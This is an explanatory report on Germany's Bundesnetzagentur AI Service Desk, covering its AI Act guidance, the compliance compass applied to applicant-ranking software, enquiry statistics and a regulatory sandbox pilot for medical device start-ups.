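Digital minister Karsten Wildberger presented the AI Service Desk at an AI conference in Frankfurt on 3 July 2025. The desk is a section of the Bundesnetzagentur's website, with information pages, an online self-check and a way to send the agency questions. In its launch announcement, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025) said the service would provide practical information on the AI Act and so increase legal certainty. The desk was mainly for businesses, especially small and medium-sized companies and start-ups, but also for authorities and other organisations. Wildberger called it a sign of how he imagined AI supervision in Germany: "business and innovation-friendly, with slim and swift structures".

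By then the bans and the duty to train staff had applied for five months. At the end of 2024, the agency had around 800 companies surveyed by telephone, and about three in ten used AI in their business. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Jahresbericht Telekommunikation 2025* (2026), the difficulties they faced were lack of time, lack of skilled staff and legal uncertainty. A website can help with legal uncertainty and, if it is well written, save companies a little time.

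### The parts of the service

The information pages explain the AI Act's risk levels, the bans, the transparency duties and the role of technical standards. A list of questions and answers covers the same topics more briefly. The agency groups similar enquiries and answers them there so that most users don't need to write in.

The guidance on AI literacy was the most immediately useful part in 2025, because Article 4 of the AI Act already bound every company that provided AI systems or used them at work. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Grundlagen der KI-Verordnung und Aufbau von KI-Kompetenz* (2025), a set of slides from June, recommends four steps:

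1. List the AI systems in use, with their purposes, risks and users.
2. Design training that fits the different roles in the company.
3. Refresh it regularly.
4. Record who learned what.

Aurin later showed companies a version in three levels, from general basics to training for particular jobs. The agency also listed what the Act does not require: standardised courses, external certificates, an AI officer or advance approval by an authority. This second list is probably more useful to a small company than the first, since it shows which expenses the company can avoid.

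The desk also pointed users to free training courses and let them contact the agency directly. The agency's written answers to questions from its June meeting give an idea of how far individual help could go. Asked whether a short note was enough to prove AI literacy, the agency gave a usable answer. It said that the Act requires no documentation in principle, but that companies should record the content, participants, length and date of training in their own interest. However, it could only tell people who asked about penalties to wait for the German law. It referred those who asked when AI in education counts as high-risk to the list in the Act, and added that the European Commission had not yet issued guidelines on it.

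The best-known part is the AI compliance compass, a series of online questions about a particular AI system. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Die Risikoklassifizierung nach der KI-Verordnung* (2025) puts the time needed at under 15 minutes. Each question comes with a short explanation and a reference to the relevant article. Users can run the whole check or only one part of it.

### How the compass handles software that ranks job applicants

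Suppose a company with 80 employees buys software that reads applications and ranks the candidates. It would go through the compass in this order:

1. **Is it an AI system?** Under Article 3, an AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Software that learned from earlier hiring decisions fits this definition. A spreadsheet that adds up points by rules the personnel department wrote itself probably does not, and the check would end there.
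2. **Is it prohibited?** Article 5 bans eight practices. Ranking applicants is not one of them, but emotion recognition at the workplace is. If the software also scores how nervous candidates look in a video interview, the company has a serious problem.
3. **Is it high-risk?** Article 6 refers to a list of sensitive uses, and employment is on it, including the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. There are exceptions for minor tasks, but not for systems that profile people, which a ranking of applicants almost certainly does. The answer is therefore yes.
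4. **Do transparency duties apply?** Article 50 covers, among other things, chatbots and artificially generated content. The ranking alone does not trigger it. A chatbot that talks to applicants would.

The company now knows that its system is probably high-risk and that, as the user rather than the developer, it must use the system as intended, monitor it and have competent people in charge of it. It does not yet know whether the system meets the rules, which depends largely on the developer's documentation and testing.

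The result has no legal force. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Act*, the desk's English start page, describes the information as non-binding guidance and says that only the national courts and the Court of Justice of the European Union can give binding interpretations of the Act. A company that gets the answer "not high-risk" can still face an order or a fine if a supervisor later disagrees. That supervisor may not be the Bundesnetzagentur, for instance if a state ministry uses the software.

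"Legal certainty" was therefore too strong a term for what the desk could provide. But the desk could make supervision more predictable, because the agency expected to become the main supervisor and was telling companies early how it read the law. This is useful in common cases like the one above, where the Act's text is fairly clear.

The law firm Härting came to a similar view shortly after the launch. It called the desk a useful starting point for small companies and found the compass helpful in clear-cut cases but unsuitable for complex or borderline ones. It noted that the agency accepts no liability for the classifications. Härting advised that the more a company's business depends on an AI system, the more it needs legal advice and a documented risk assessment. Law firms have an interest in this conclusion because they sell such advice, but the agency's own disclaimer supports it.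 No business association seems to have published a detailed assessment of the desk.

### What changed with the mandate

The missing mandate limited the desk less than the agency's other AI work, because explaining a law requires no enforcement powers. But if a company's enquiry had revealed a banned AI system in July 2025, the agency could only have explained the ban.

Section 12 of the KI-MIG later gave this kind of work a legal basis as part of the agency's task of supporting innovation. The government bill estimated about 1.9 posts for that task. When the law took effect in July 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur called the desk a key instrument of that support. The service had changed little and still centred on the compass, help with AI literacy and information on the rules, which now included European guidelines and codes of practice.

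The Service Desk's pages need regular updating. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Frequently Asked Questions* records that the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a package of EU amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026, changing the AI literacy requirements and extending the deadlines for high-risk systems. A company that had planned its hiring software around the agency's September 2025 slides, which gave 2 August 2026 as the start date, had to plan again. The English start page still described the Bundesnetzagentur as "currently set to play a key role", below a link to the news that the agency had taken on its new role. This is a minor slip, but users can't easily tell which information is out of date.

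### Staff, cost and use

The agency has published neither a budget nor a headcount for the desk, and the government's combined staffing figure for AI and online platforms does not show it separately. The agency's project group on AI, set up in 2024 with staff from several departments, looked after the service. The group also supported the drafting of the German law, contributed to EU guidelines and worked on the sandbox. The desk used no outside consultants, so its main cost was probably staff time.

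The German federal government counted 50,556 page views and about 90 enquiries for the AI Service Desk from July 2025 to 26 January 2026. Companies sent 50 of the enquiries and authorities sent five. The government did not say who sent the rest.

| Topic of enquiry | Companies | Authorities | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act in general | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| AI literacy | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Compliance compass | 9 | 0 | 9 |
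| High-risk AI | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Events | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Transparency duties | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sandboxes, penalties, copyright, the desk itself (one each) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 5 | 55 |

Around 240 page views a day is respectable for a specialised government website, though one person opening several pages counts several times. Enquiries were few, at about three a week, or one for every 560 page views. Even if each took half a day to answer, they would not have filled one full-time job, so most of the effort must have gone into writing and updating the pages and the compass.

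The number of enquiries may have been low because the pages answered most questions, as intended. It may also have been low because few companies had begun to work on the AI Act, or because they did not want to describe a doubtful system to their future supervisor. The figures are not enough to establish which explanation is right, but the topics make the first slightly less likely, because half of the 55 enquiries were about the Act in general or AI literacy, and only five were about high-risk systems, where the difficult questions are.

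Demand is likely to rise now that the agency can act on complaints. It became Germany's coordinator for online platforms in May 2024 and, in that role, received 884 reports through its complaints portal that year. This is only a rough indication, because the public's complaints about platforms differ from companies' questions about AI. Smaller mandates bring in much less. In 2025, the agency registered 151 complaints and enquiries about geoblocking, where online shops restrict customers by country.

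### Meetings with companies and their advisers

The project group also explained the AI Act in person and online. The agency has held virtual network meetings on digital topics since 2023, and three of the four in 2025 were about AI. The 24 June meeting covered the basics of the Act and AI literacy, the 18 September meeting covered risk classification and the compass, and the December meeting covered technical standards. The June and September meetings each lasted 90 minutes.

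Just over 300 people attended the four meetings in total. The meetings were mainly for organisations that advise small businesses, such as the states' digital agencies, competence centres and trade associations. One participant could therefore pass the information on to many companies, though nobody seems to have measured how many participants did so.

The agency and the AI Village in Hürth, near Cologne, offered a series of consultation sessions called "Coffee with the Regulator", where companies and start-ups could bring their own cases and discuss with agency staff how to interpret the Act. These sessions were probably closer to real advice than anything on the website. The agency did not publish the number of participants.

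### The sandbox simulation

The Bundesnetzagentur's most demanding preparatory project was a trial run of the AI regulatory sandbox, which it carried out from May to December 2025 with Hesse's digital ministry and the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection (BfDI). Two medical device start-ups took part. For each, the authorities drew up a schedule that served as the sandbox plan, consulted specialists from other authorities and research, and finished with an exit report containing recommendations. The sandbox phase itself took about five months.

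The project tried out only the advisory part of a sandbox and did no technical testing, because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, BfDI and Hessian Ministry for Digitalisation and Innovation's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026). The government has budgeted for this advisory part, but the AI Act also intends sandboxes for training, testing and validating systems, and the agency still has no experience of that.

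The three authorities drew fairly strict conclusions about who should get a place:

- The company's legal question should be one that a lawyer cannot simply resolve, and other companies should have an interest in the answer. A general need for advice is not enough.
- The product should be advanced enough to test but still open to changes.
- The availability of suitable test data should be clear before the project starts.
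- The company must provide competent staff with enough time.

Judged by the third test, neither start-up in the trial would have been ready for technical testing. The authorities suggested admitting products at different stages, with a legal feasibility check early and a technical check shortly before launch. They also found that companies often expect more than a sandbox can give, since it offers guidance on the rules but no legal counsel. The Service Desk will therefore remain the main source of free help from the agency for most small companies.

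The most concrete result is a roadmap for manufacturers who add AI to a medical device that already meets EU rules. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Hochrisiko-KI-Anforderungen für KI-basierte Medizinprodukte* (2025) compares each of the AI Act's high-risk duties with the Medical Devices Regulation. Manufacturers can build many of the new duties into existing procedures, such as risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale. Others require new work, like checking the quality of training data or protecting a model against manipulated inputs.

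The comparison also revealed problems that are not apparent from the AI Act alone. The Act lets small companies submit simplified technical documentation, but the medical device rules do not, so small device manufacturers gain little from it. At the end of 2025, the Act's procedure for real-world tests outside a sandbox did not cover medical devices, so their makers needed a sandbox place for such tests. The Commission had proposed to change this.

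Medical devices were useful for practising cooperation between authorities, but less useful as preparation for the agency's own cases, which will concern areas such as hiring and education rather than medical products.

The partners presented their results on 17 March 2026. The Bundesnetzagentur said that the exit report and written proof of participation could significantly speed up a product's conformity assessment, the check it must pass before sale. This is plausible, but the simulation could not confirm it because the products were at such an early stage. Hesse's digital minister, Kristina Sinemus, called the simulation pioneering work and asked for clarity about the structure of the AI Act as soon as possible. The two cases took three authorities and several supporting organisations five months, whereas the bill's estimate gives the permanent sandbox little more than three posts.
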